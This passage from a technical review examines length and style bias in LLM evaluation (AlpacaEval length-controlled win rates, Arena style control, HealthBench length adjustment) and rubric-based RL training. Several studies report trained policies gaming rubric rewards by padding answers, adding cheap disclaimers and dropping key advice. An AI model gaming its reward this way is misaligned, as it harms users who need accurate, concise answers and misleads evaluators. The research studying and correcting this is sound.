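Researchers now have to replace the default judge, GPT-4 Turbo, because it can no longer assess new models through OpenAI's API. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed shutdown dates for every version, the last of them 23 October 2026. The baseline's answers are still usable because AlpacaEval stores them. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o both to judge the comparisons and to write the baseline answers. They report that training raised the LC win rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 31.7% to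 45.3%, and note that the strong correlation with Chatbot Arena applies to the default judge and baseline, which they did not use.

The published instruction difficulties also come from GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts on the models in the original leaderboard. Anyone who changes the judge or the baseline must either re-estimate the difficulties, which takes verdicts on many models, or assume that the old ones still apply. Tsai and colleagues' 45.3% can therefore be compared with their own 31.7%, but not with the 40.4% that Claude 3 Opus scored in 2024.

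## What length control misses, and wider corrections for style

An LC win rate estimates a result nobody observed, so it depends on the regression's assumptions. Dubois and colleagues tested the method on only one benchmark, with fairly simple English instructions and a single judge prompt, and they didn't correct for formatting or tone. Later corrections address some of these limitations for human votes and rubric scores.

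### When the longer answers are also the better ones

The regression attributes any advantage that correlates with length to length itself. This can be wrong, as with the bicarbonate warning, which makes the answer both longer and better. The LC win rate is accurate only if no such confounder (a common cause of length and preference) remains after the regression accounts for the model and the difficulty of the instruction.

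Suppose a model knows half of the benchmark's topics well. It writes more than the baseline on those topics and wins 70% of the time, but writes as much as the baseline on the rest and wins 30%. All the instructions are equally hard for the baseline, and the judge counts useful facts and ignores length. The raw win rate is 50%, and none of it comes from length bias. It would still be 50% at equal length if the long answers could be trimmed without losing any facts. But because the model wins more often when its answers are longer, the regression (leaving aside its penalties) fits a large length coefficient and predicts a 30% win rate at equal length, so the correction wrongly removes 20 points.

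The error can also go the other way. Suppose the judge does favour length, but the model rambles when it doesn't know the answer. The bias makes its long answers more likely to win, but they are also more likely to be wrong. If the two effects cancel out, the length coefficient is close to zero, and the LC win rate doesn't correct for the bias.

The instruction term removes only some of this confounding. Each instruction has one difficulty number for all the tested models, so the term can't account for one model being better at chemistry and another at law.

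Dubois and colleagues can reply that agreement with people's votes on Chatbot Arena rose after the correction. If the correction had mostly removed quality, it should have fallen. This is a reasonable defence of the leaderboard as a whole, but it doesn't show that the correction is right for any particular model. It also depends on how the voters respond to length.

### The baseline's length as a standard

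The correction compares answers at the baseline's length, which averages 2,049 characters for GPT-4 Turbo, though nobody chose this as the right length for an answer. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that comparing answers as if they were equally long is a simplifying assumption.

Recalculating the leaderboard for another baseline changes the opponent but not the length, because the coefficients still describe answers of the same length as GPT-4 Turbo's. The choice of length can affect the ranking, since each model has its own length coefficient. Suppose model A from the worked example has non-length terms that add up to −0.4 and a length coefficient of 0.9, while model B has −0.5 and 0.2. At the baseline's length, A leads by 40.1% to 37.8%. If both wrote answers one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's, the same regression would put B ahead by 34.2% to 25.2%.

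*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* proposes stating the length in the request. A user who asks about the tennis player Coco Gauff might want a few sentences on a phone or several pages on a laptop, and an instruction such as "The answer should be 300 words or less" tells the model which. The paper adds a word limit to 802 of AlpacaEval's instructions. Each limit is the length of the shortest answer from three strong models, and that answer also serves as the baseline. An answer over the limit loses automatically. Otherwise, a GPT-4 judge compares it with the baseline without seeing the limit.

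The limits change the ranking considerably. The table's last column shows the win rate among only the answers that stayed within the limit, which is the overall win rate divided by the share of answers that did so.

| Model | Ordinary LC win rate | Answers over the limit | Win rate with limits | Win rate among answers within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 39.0% | 35.7% | 58.5% |
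| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 55.0% | 49.3% | 29.2% | 57.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 40.5% | 37.0% | 32.9% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.4% | 10.2% | 38.5% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.9% | 7.0% | 22.5% | 24.2% |

Llama 3 70B ranks first when the instructions set length limits because it stays within them. When only answers within the limit are compared, all eight chat models that took both tests rank in the same order as they do by ordinary LC win rate. This is some evidence for the LC ranking, since the order holds when the instructions explicitly ask for shorter answers. It isn't conclusive, because the models broke different limits, so the last column covers a different set of instructions for each model.

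### A score that still moves with length

The same paper shows that choosing the right length can raise an LC win rate. It first trains Llama 3 8B to obey word limits, using ordinary pairs of preferred and rejected answers with a limit added to the prompt. When the preferred answer is longer, the training data also includes a copy of the pair with a limit that only the shorter answer meets, which reverses the preference.

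Without a word limit, this model's LC win rate was 26.5%. When the researchers added word limits and scaled them up or down together, it ranged from 23% to 29%. That six-point range is wider than the 3.6-point gain from training (the original Llama 3 8B scored 22.9%). At its best length, the model scored about as well as Mistral Medium. Anyone who tried several lengths and published only the best result could therefore report an improvement that came from the prompt.

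Some of the movement may reflect real differences in quality. In a related test, the researchers scaled the limits down to a tenth, which left most of them below 50 words. A model that has to explain something in 50 words will leave out material the user needed, and a good measure should score it lower. The range is also modest compared with the 41-point change in GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate caused by one sentence in the prompt. Length control reduces the sensitivity to length, but two LC win rates a few points apart may still differ only because the models had different target lengths.

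### What the correction leaves alone

Formatting and tone are part of the direct effect, so the LC win rate still includes their influence. When Soumik tested five judges on identical content, four clearly preferred Markdown. With such a judge, a policy can raise its LC win rate by turning paragraphs into lists of the same length. Length control also offers no general protection against manipulation of the judge, and giving the same uninformative answer to every prompt has achieved a high LC win rate.

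Correcting the evaluation doesn't change the reward. If an extractor keeps writing criteria that favour long answers, the policy will learn to write long answers, and the LC win rate will only adjust for their length afterwards. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* objects to length penalties in benchmarks in general because they do not fix the problem at its source.

Dubois and colleagues think their correction could also work inside reinforcement learning from human feedback, but leave this to future work. They mention earlier reward models that learn to predict an answer's length along with its reward, so that researchers can separate the two. That approach requires training the reward model, which isn't possible when the judge is a closed commercial model. For now, the LC win rate affects training mainly when people use it to choose between methods, as in Zhao and colleagues'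 comparison of two versions of DPO.

### Style control on human votes

Chatbot Arena's operators extended the regression to formatting and applied it to people's votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) starts from the site's usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength β and predicts each vote from the difference between two strengths. Style control adds four terms:

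P(voter prefers A to B) = logistic[ (β_A − β_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄ ]

The four *z* values measure how A and B differ in length (in tokens) and in their numbers of Markdown headers, bold elements and lists. Each is a relative difference, (A − B) ÷ (A + B), which is then normalised. Before normalisation, 520 tokens against 500 gives 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33. AlpacaEval's length term would be the same for both 20-token gaps. The γ coefficients are the same for every chatbot, so a developer can't distort them much by truncating one model's answers, as the cheater did with AlpacaEval.

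LMSYS fitted the regression with both kinds of feature and with each kind alone:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and Markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If normalisation gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, an answer that is one standard deviation longer wins 56.2% of the votes between two equally strong chatbots. An answer of the same length with one standard deviation more lists wins only 50.8%.

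The second row also shows confounding. Without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists is more than three times as large, because answers with more lists tend to be longer and the coefficient includes some of the effect of length. LMSYS could correct this because length is easy to measure. If the longer answers also contain more useful facts, the coefficient for length likewise includes some of the effect of those facts, and the regression can't separate the two because it has no variable for useful facts. LMSYS gives the example of a chain of reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and more accurate. LMSYS calls its analysis observational and said it hoped to run randomised trials.

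The correction moved some chatbots a long way. These are ranks in the overall table of August 2024, where several models could share a rank:

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

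Users had been puzzled that the two "mini" models shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by most accounts a much more capable model. On the harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, while GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh.

The regression treats each feature as if it could change while the others stayed fixed, but in practice they tend to change together. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert (2026)* reports that prompting a model for one style also changes others, so a model asked to be brief may come across as less expert. A coefficient for length can therefore include the effects of traits the regression leaves out.

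### Whether people share the judges' taste

Arena voters tend to choose longer answers, as did the LLM judges of that time. But the votes don't show that people like padding. When Bharadwaj and colleagues used a model to express the same content at greater length, the majority of their human voters chose the longer version in only about a third of the pairs. On the Arena, the longer answer usually had different content, and often more of it. Both results make sense if people like additional content but dislike padding, though the Arena's regression can't confirm this.

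The evidence on formatting is less consistent. At equal length, LMSYS found only small effects, whereas Movva and colleagues estimated that Markdown raised the predicted win rate by 19 points in LMArena data. LMSYS divided the effect among three counts that tend to rise together, while Movva and colleagues measured a single feature for Markdown as a whole. This difference may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

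This matters for the LC win rate because the main evidence for it is the rise in correlation with the Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Dubois and colleagues published that figure in April 2024, four months before style control, so they compared their ranking with votes not corrected for length. Removing the effect of length can improve agreement even with voters who favour longer answers, if the judge favours them much more strongly. Suppose the judge gives long answers a bonus of 3 and the voters give them a bonus of 1. Removing the judge's bonus reduces the difference between them from 2 to 1, although the voters still reward length.

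The higher correlation therefore suggests that GPT-4 Turbo gave length more weight than the voters did. It doesn't show that length should have no weight, since removing only part of the effect might have matched the votes even better. Comparing the results with the style-controlled Arena ranking would test whether the two corrections agree, but they rest on similar assumptions, so both could remove the same useful content.

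### Emoji and tone

By 2025, chatbots on the Arena had become more emotionally expressive. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emoji count and the answer's tone to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and was told to ignore the user's messages and how cheerful or sad the topic was.

| Feature | Coefficient |
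|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 |
| Headers | 0.029 |
| Lists | 0.020 |
| Bold | 0.014 |
| Emoji | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 |

Length was still by far the strongest feature. Voters tended to prefer friendly answers, but emoji made almost no difference once the regression included tone. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7, which wrote more soberly, rose.

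Tone looks more important in the uncorrected win rates, where very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes and negative ones in 78%. These figures don't account for which chatbot wrote the answer or how long it was, so they would be high even if tone had no effect, as long as the better chatbots were also more cheerful. Chen, Chiang and colleagues warn that positive tone and quality may go together in ways their regression doesn't control for.

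The right tone depends on the request. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, and Chen, Chiang and colleagues suspect that this comes from users who asked the chatbot to "roast" them. An insulting answer does what those users asked, so a correction that treats its tone as mere style gives it too little credit. The LLM judges in Lukassen and colleagues' tests strongly disliked all emotional language, even cheerful language, but those tests used mathematics and science questions, and people might dislike emotional language in those answers just as much.

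### Length-adjusted rubric scores

Rubric scores need a different correction because there is no second answer to compare length with. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) introduced one for HealthBench. The correction applies to the original benchmark, its Hard and Consensus variants, and HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 conversations in which clinicians ask for help with their work.

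OpenAI's reason is the one that Mahmoud and colleagues' count of presence-based criteria suggests: longer answers have more chances to meet positive criteria, even if they are no more useful or safe. The adjustment is a straight line:

adjusted score = raw score − *p* × (average length − 2,000) ÷ 500

Length is in characters, scores run from 0 to 100, and *p* is the penalty in points for every 500 characters. The penalty is 2.99 for the original HealthBench, 3.92 for the Hard variant, 0.20 for Consensus and 1.47 for HealthBench Professional. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters receive a bonus at the same rate. The Consensus penalty is probably so small because models already score about 95 there, which leaves little room for longer answers to raise the score.

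OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has enough data for a worked example. On HealthBench, GPT-5.5 had a raw score of 58.4, and its answers averaged 2,313 characters, 313 over the 2,000-character limit. The penalty is 2.99 × 313 ÷ 500, or 1.9 points, so its adjusted score is 56.5. GPT-5.6 Sol had a lower raw score of 55.6, but its answers averaged 1,764 characters, 236 under the limit. It gains 2.99 × 236 ÷ 500, or 1.4 points, so its adjusted score is 57.0, higher than GPT-5.5's.

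| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw HealthBench score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2,285 | 58.7 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,930 | 55.4 | 55.8 |

GPT-6 Astra goes from third place to first. On HealthBench Professional, the adjustment lowers the same five models' scores by 3.5 to 5.4 points but leaves their order unchanged.

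The adjustment also changes how much a new version appears to have improved. From GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant, the raw HealthBench score rose by 3.0 points and the adjusted score by 1.8, so by this formula, longer answers account for 40% of the raw improvement. On HealthBench Professional, the raw score rose by 6.9 points and the adjusted score by 5.5.

The method has begun to spread beyond OpenAI. *InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, reports only the length-adjusted score for HealthBench Professional. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company NAVER, still uses unadjusted scores for HealthBench Hard. Its rubric-trained model scores highest in the comparison, but longer answers may account for part of the lead.

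### A fixed penalty and a fitted regression

OpenAI estimated the penalties by running several of its own models at different verbosity settings and measuring how the scores changed. Each model answered the same questions at every setting, so its knowledge stayed the same while the length varied. AlpacaEval's regression estimates the effect of length from a model's longer and shorter answers to different instructions. A model may write more on the topics it knows best, so that estimate may partly reflect knowledge.

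A model at a higher setting adds useful content as well as padding, and the length penalty offsets the average value of both. OpenAI acknowledges that longer answers can be better when they include valuable information. If the extra criteria a longer answer meets are sound, it deserves the points, and the penalty makes more sense as a way to account for the reader's time than as a way to remove bias. A busy clinician may well want a large penalty, but the same penalty could be too large for a patient who needs an unfamiliar diagnosis explained.

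The two corrections differ in several other ways:

| | AlpacaEval's LC win rate | HealthBench adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of length | fitted separately for each model | the same for every model |
| Standard of comparison | the baseline's answer to each instruction | 2,000 characters |
| Effect of very long answers | levels off | keeps growing at the same rate |
| What a reader needs to check it | every verdict and length, and the instruction difficulties | the raw score and the average length |

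A shared penalty is harder to manipulate, because a developer's own answers can't change it. It also means that rankings don't depend on the choice of 2,000 characters as the standard length. With a standard of 1,000, every HealthBench Professional score would fall by another 2.9 points and the order would stay the same. When each model has its own length coefficient, the choice of standard length can change the order, as the AlpacaEval example with models A and B shows.

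The disadvantage is that the penalty for added length is the same for all models, however useful the addition. Suppose two models each add 500 characters on HealthBench Professional. One gains 3 raw points from a precise warning about a drug interaction, and the other gains 0.5 from general advice. After the penalty, the first has gained 1.5 points and the second has lost 1.0, so the adjustment still rewards the more useful addition. But if the warning were worth 1.47 raw points, the same as the penalty, the model's adjusted score wouldn't change, even if the warning could save a life. The penalty may also be wrong for other developers' models, since OpenAI estimated it from its own.

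A linear adjustment gives strange results for answers much shorter or longer than models normally write. On HealthBench Hard, the formula would add 15.7 points to an empty answer because it is 2,000 characters shorter than the standard. For comparison, GPT-5.3 Instant's raw score on that benchmark was 17.8. No developer would submit empty answers, but a policy trained directly on the adjusted score could learn to cut a difficult explanation if that scores higher than attempting it. OpenAI uses the adjustment for evaluation and doesn't mention the penalty in the models' prompts.

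Neither correction adjusts for formatting or tone. These affect HealthBench scores only if the rubric or the grader rewards them, but an LLM judge that compares whole answers can respond to them directly.

### LC win rates in late 2026

LC win rates still appear in 2026 papers on preference training, but those papers don't show how common the measure is. Tsai and colleagues replaced the retired judge with GPT-4o, but other papers could use a different substitute, so an LC win rate published now means little unless the paper also names the judge and the baseline.

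## Training runs: what happens when criteria become the reward

A training run can show whether extracted criteria improve the trained model. Rezaei and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with several rewards and reported both raw and length-controlled (LC) win rates on AlpacaEval. Training on criteria extracted from answer pairs raised both win rates, but the raw rate rose far more.

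### OnlineRubrics at equal length

| Reward used in training | Raw win rate | LC win rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 30.0% | 28.2% | 1.8 |
| LLM judge's overall mark | 42.2% | 26.9% | 15.3 |
| Rubrics written by o3-mini from the prompt | 39.5% | 28.2% | 11.3 |
| Human rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% | 18.4 |
| Human rubrics and a fixed set of general criteria | 44.4% | 30.3% | 14.1 |
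| Human rubrics and criteria extracted from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% | 18.7 |
| Human rubrics and criteria from answer pairs, original model as control | 54.0% | 31.5% | 22.5 |
| Human rubrics and criteria from answer pairs, previous policy as control | 55.0% | 30.4% | 24.6 |

Training with criteria from answer pairs raised the raw win rate by 24.0 points and the length-controlled (LC) win rate by 3.3 when the original model was the control. With the previous policy as the control, the gains were 25.0 and 2.2 points. Most of the raw gain therefore disappears after controlling for length. Human rubrics alone raised the raw win rate by 16.4 points and lowered the LC win rate by 0.2, so criteria from answer pairs beat them by about 8 points on the raw win rate and by 2.4 to 3.5 points on the LC win rate.

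(The text of the paper credits the original-model variant with both 55.0% and 31.5%, but in its results table the 55.0% belongs to the other variant. The text also gives 26.9% as the LC win rate for human rubrics, where the table has 28.0%. The figures here follow the table.)

The 24-point gain can't be split into 3.3 points from quality and the rest from length, because the effect of each on the win rate depends on the other. Suppose the regression's terms for an untrained model add up to −2, which gives a win rate of 11.9%. Training then adds 1 through better content and 1 through extra length, so the win rate rises to 50%. Either change alone would have raised it to 26.9%, so whichever we count first gets credit for 15 points and the other gets 23. The length coefficient can also include the value of useful material that made the answers longer, so some of the remaining roughly 20 points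 may have been real improvement.

The fixed criteria, which are the same for every prompt and are meant to prevent reward hacking, deserve more attention than the paper gives them. Adding them to the human rubrics lowered the raw win rate by 2 points but raised the LC win rate by 2.3. Criteria extracted from answer pairs beat the fixed criteria by about 10 points on raw win rate, but by only 1.2 or 0.1 on LC win rate. After controlling for length, a list that doesn't depend on the answers achieved most of what the extractor did.

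Differences this small may be noise. Zhao and colleagues reported a standard error of 0.77 points for another model's LC win rate on the same 805 instructions. If the error here is similar, a lead of 3.5 points is probably more than chance variation between instructions, but a lead of 1.2 may not be. This estimate doesn't include variation between training runs. The target length also matters. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, changing it moved one model's LC win rate by six points.

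The October 2025 version of the OnlineRubrics paper doesn't report how long the answers were. The gap between the raw and length-controlled win rates is widest for the two variants that used criteria drawn from answer pairs, which suggests that these policies gained more from length than the one trained on human rubrics alone. But the gap also depends on how closely the judge's verdicts on each model follow length, so it doesn't measure length itself.

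Tests with an answer key avoid the problem because style doesn't affect whether an answer is marked correct. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, the two OnlineRubrics variants scored 37.6% and 38.1% after training on expert prompts, compared with 36.2% for human rubrics alone and 34.7% for the untrained model. The lead over human rubrics is three or four questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the lead was at most 0.6 points. These results give some support to the idea that extracted criteria improve substance, but the effect is small.

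### More criteria met, worse answers

Three studies from 2026 measured more directly what rubric rewards do to answers. Their rubrics came mostly from RubricHub, a dataset that language models wrote before training began. Only one run, in *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), added criteria extracted from answer pairs during training. The other runs show how a policy responds to a list of criteria, but they are only indirect evidence about the errors an extractor makes.

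Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on medical and scientific prompts, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). In the medical run with the weak grader, their panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the credit the grader had newly given early in training, and 65% by the end. With the stronger grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Medical answers became 4.1 times as long with the weak grader and 2.8 times as long with the stronger one.

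The stronger grader made fewer mistakes, but the answers still got worse. In the medical run with this grader, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Three models judging with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but the same three judging without it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Both setups produced a majority verdict on 432 prompts, and on 304 of these the judges chose the trained model with the rubric and the untrained model without it.

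The judges without the rubric also marked each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The judges' instructions help explain the verdict. The judges had to mark conciseness before giving an overall mark, and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. Judges with other instructions might have given length less weight. The fall in factual correctness is harder to attribute to the instructions, because the number of incorrect claims also rose during training.

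### Which criteria the policy learned to meet

Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight in these rubrics, and Mahmoud and colleagues divide them into smaller groups. The last column below estimates each group's share of the total gain in rubric score by multiplying the group's weight by its change and dividing by the total gain of 13.5 percentage points.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training | Share of the gain |
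|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts or topics to include | 70.6% | 24.1% | 38.5% | 75% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | 22% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | 5% |
| Absence of errors or unwanted content | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% | −1% |

Disclaimers are the clearest example of how a policy gains easy points, because advice to see a doctor fits almost any medical answer. Disclaimer criteria supplied over a fifth of the gain but carried less than a tenth of the weight, while style criteria supplied only about a twentieth of the gain. When the researchers followed the same prompts through training, answer length correlated only weakly with the number of style criteria met (0.11), and more strongly with the number met for disclaimers (0.42) and facts (0.47). Content criteria, including disclaimers, therefore did more to lengthen these answers than style criteria did.

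The pattern was weaker on HealthBench, where the same policy's answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters and the overall mark fell by only 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues consider the smaller effects consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which presence-based criteria carry 76.1% of the weight. That balance could explain the smaller changes in rubric scores. The smaller fall in the overall mark probably comes from the prompts instead, because the policy never trained on those rubrics and the judges who gave that mark never saw them.

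### Adding up criteria or grouping them

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports an even sharper reversal and attributes it to the way rubrics combine criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

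The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave these scores. It agreed with physicians' verdicts almost as well as the average physician did (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the size of the fall depends on the judge. When the judge was a model from the same family as the training grader, appropriateness fell only from 78.0 to 69.8.

When a reward simply adds up criteria, a correct decision to send someone to hospital may earn as much as a reminder to drink water, which is much easier to produce. The policy can therefore make up for a missing decision with several easy additions. The researchers checked this before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, no more than the 1.1-point change from a paraphrase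 that kept the content the same.

Their remedy, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort the criteria into two to five groups before training. A group earns its combined weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

reward = weight of the fully met groups ÷ total weight

Each group's description also ends with a failure clause, which names something that voids the group, such as delaying urgent care.

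Grouping would change the result in the kettle example, where the polished answer B beat the plain answer A by 0.82 to 0.76 despite leaving out the rinse. If the acid, the waiting time and the rinse form one group with a weight of 13, and the headings form another with a weight of 4, A keeps its 0.76 and B drops to 4 ÷ 17, or 0.24. But if the rinse and the headings share a group, A fails it because it has no headings, B fails it because it has no rinse, and both score 10 ÷ 17, or 0.59. An unwarranted style criterion can then cancel the credit for a correct instruction, which it could not do in a simple sum.

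The researchers compared ProRubric with other changes to the reward. The KL penalty in the last two rows discourages the policy from drifting from the untrained model.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Criteria added up | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Added up, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
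| Added up, with new weights | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Added up, plus one criterion on appropriateness | 33.7 | 34.2 | 10,600 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewording | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, plus one criterion on appropriateness | 35.3 | 43.1 | 9,200 |
| Added up, with a strong KL penalty | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |
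| ProRubric, with a weaker KL penalty | 30.5 | 48.0 | 4,900 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, and ProRubric recovered 10.8. This is good evidence that summing the scores causes part of the loss, because the requirements stayed the same. More than 60% of the loss remained in both cases. The researchers acknowledge that ProRubric still adds up the scores of its groups, so extra material can still raise the total score.

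The run with new weights tests the role of formatting, along with other changes. It tripled the weight of critical criteria and gave no weight to duplicates or to formatting criteria, which made up 7.2% of the list. Appropriateness stayed at 25.3. Formatting criteria can't have been the main cause of the fall in this dataset, since the policy did just as badly without any reward for meeting them.

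### Where judges preferred the trained model

Rubric training made answers worse in only some domains. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also covers science, dialogue and writing. Two judges compared answers from the trained and untrained models without seeing a rubric, and were told to take unnecessary length into account. The table gives the share of decided pairs in which each judge preferred the model trained on the ordinary sum. The last column uses a set of appropriateness criteria that applies to every domain.

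| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the trained model | Change in appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 34.3% | 6.4% | −28.9 |
| Science | 98.8% | 9.7% | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | 75.7% | 55.1% | −7.1 |
| Writing | 100.0% | 98.6% | +16.0 |

On writing tasks, the trained model won almost every decided pair, and its answers also became more appropriate. The researchers don't know why. They suggest that writing policies may work new material into the text instead of adding it at the end.

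In science, the judges disagreed almost completely. The trained model's answers covered more, but when DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred them, they passed a separate redundancy check at most 1% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro evidently favored the extra coverage despite the repetition, and GPT-5.6-luna did not. Without human readers, it is hard to say which preference was right.

The domains differ in their rubrics as well as their tasks. The science rubrics average 7.5 criteria per question, some with negative weights, while those in the other domains average 27 to 32, all with positive weights. Medicine may have suffered most because many of its criteria can be met by naming something. In science, 195 of 300 edits that only named an item left the reward unchanged.

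### A reward for precision

Ryu and colleagues address the problem by penalizing unnecessary sentences. They call the ordinary rubric score recall, because it measures how much of the desired content an answer includes. Their reward, FORK, combines recall with precision, the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct.

To decide which sentences are necessary, a grader first matches each criterion to the sentences that help to meet it. Every criterion has one credit, which these sentences share equally. If four sentences make the same point, each gets a quarter. A sentence can collect credit from several criteria, and it counts as necessary if its total reaches a threshold that the grader sets for that answer. The grader checks factual correctness separately. With *P* for precision and *R* for recall, the reward is

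reward = (1 + β²) × P × R ÷ (β² × P + R)

A β above 1 gives recall more influence than precision. Suppose β is 1, an answer has a recall of 0.8, and eight of its ten sentences are necessary and correct. Precision is also 0.8, so the reward is 0.8. If the policy adds ten sentences of padding, recall and the ordinary rubric score don't change, but precision falls to 0.4 and the reward drops to 0.53.

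The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RubricHub's medical prompts, and GPT-5.4 evaluated the results. The win rates are against the untrained model.

| Training reward | Recall | Precision | Average length (characters) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – |
| Ordinary rubric score | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Ordinary score plus two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
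| OnlineRubrics | 38.7% | 26.8% | 8,736 | 10.6% |
| FORK (β = 1) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

FORK made the answers 62% shorter than the ordinary score did and raised the win rate from 3.1% to 68.0%, but lowered recall by about 3 points. The paper's abstract reports the gain as 10.6% to 68.0% because its baseline is OnlineRubrics, the best of the ordinary rubric methods. In science, a version with β = 1.25 cut the average length from 4,453 to 3,038 characters and raised the win rate from 38.6% to 61.5%.

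The judge used the same prompt as in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, so its criteria included conciseness, which FORK rewards. FORK's answers beat the untrained model's even though they were about 1,100 characters longer and scored lower on conciseness (4.49 against 5.58). They won mainly on completeness (5.73 against 4.83) and safety.

Precision can only be as good as the rubric. If an extractor writes an unwarranted criterion about scaling up a chemical synthesis, a sentence about scaling up can count as necessary. A useful sentence that no criterion mentions may count as padding. FORK also discards headings and greetings before it counts sentences, so they don't lower precision, but headings still raise recall when a criterion requires them. FORK therefore works much better against padding than against criteria that wrongly require formatting.

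### Extracted criteria in the same test

The OnlineRubrics run is the closest link between these studies and the extractor. Ryu and colleagues applied the method to the same rubrics as in the ordinary run, with the untrained model as the control. Its answers were 5% shorter than with the rubrics alone, and GPT-5.4 gave them higher marks for all five qualities it assessed, including factual correctness. They were still 3.6 times as long as the untrained model's and scored only 1.79 out of 7 for conciseness.

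Extraction therefore reduced the damage slightly in this run, and most of the extra length would have appeared without it. The researchers didn't count how many of the new criteria concerned style, so this result doesn't show that the extractor avoided style criteria. The extractor probably also had less influence than in the original study, because RubricHub's medical rubrics have around 30 criteria each, while the human rubrics Rezaei and colleagues used averaged 10 or 18.

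The win rate of 10.6% is far below the one in the original study, where OnlineRubrics beat the untrained model in 68% of comparisons on general prompts. The prompts, rubrics and graders all differed, but the judge's instructions may matter as much. Rezaei and colleagues asked their judge to consider depth and detail and to ignore length.

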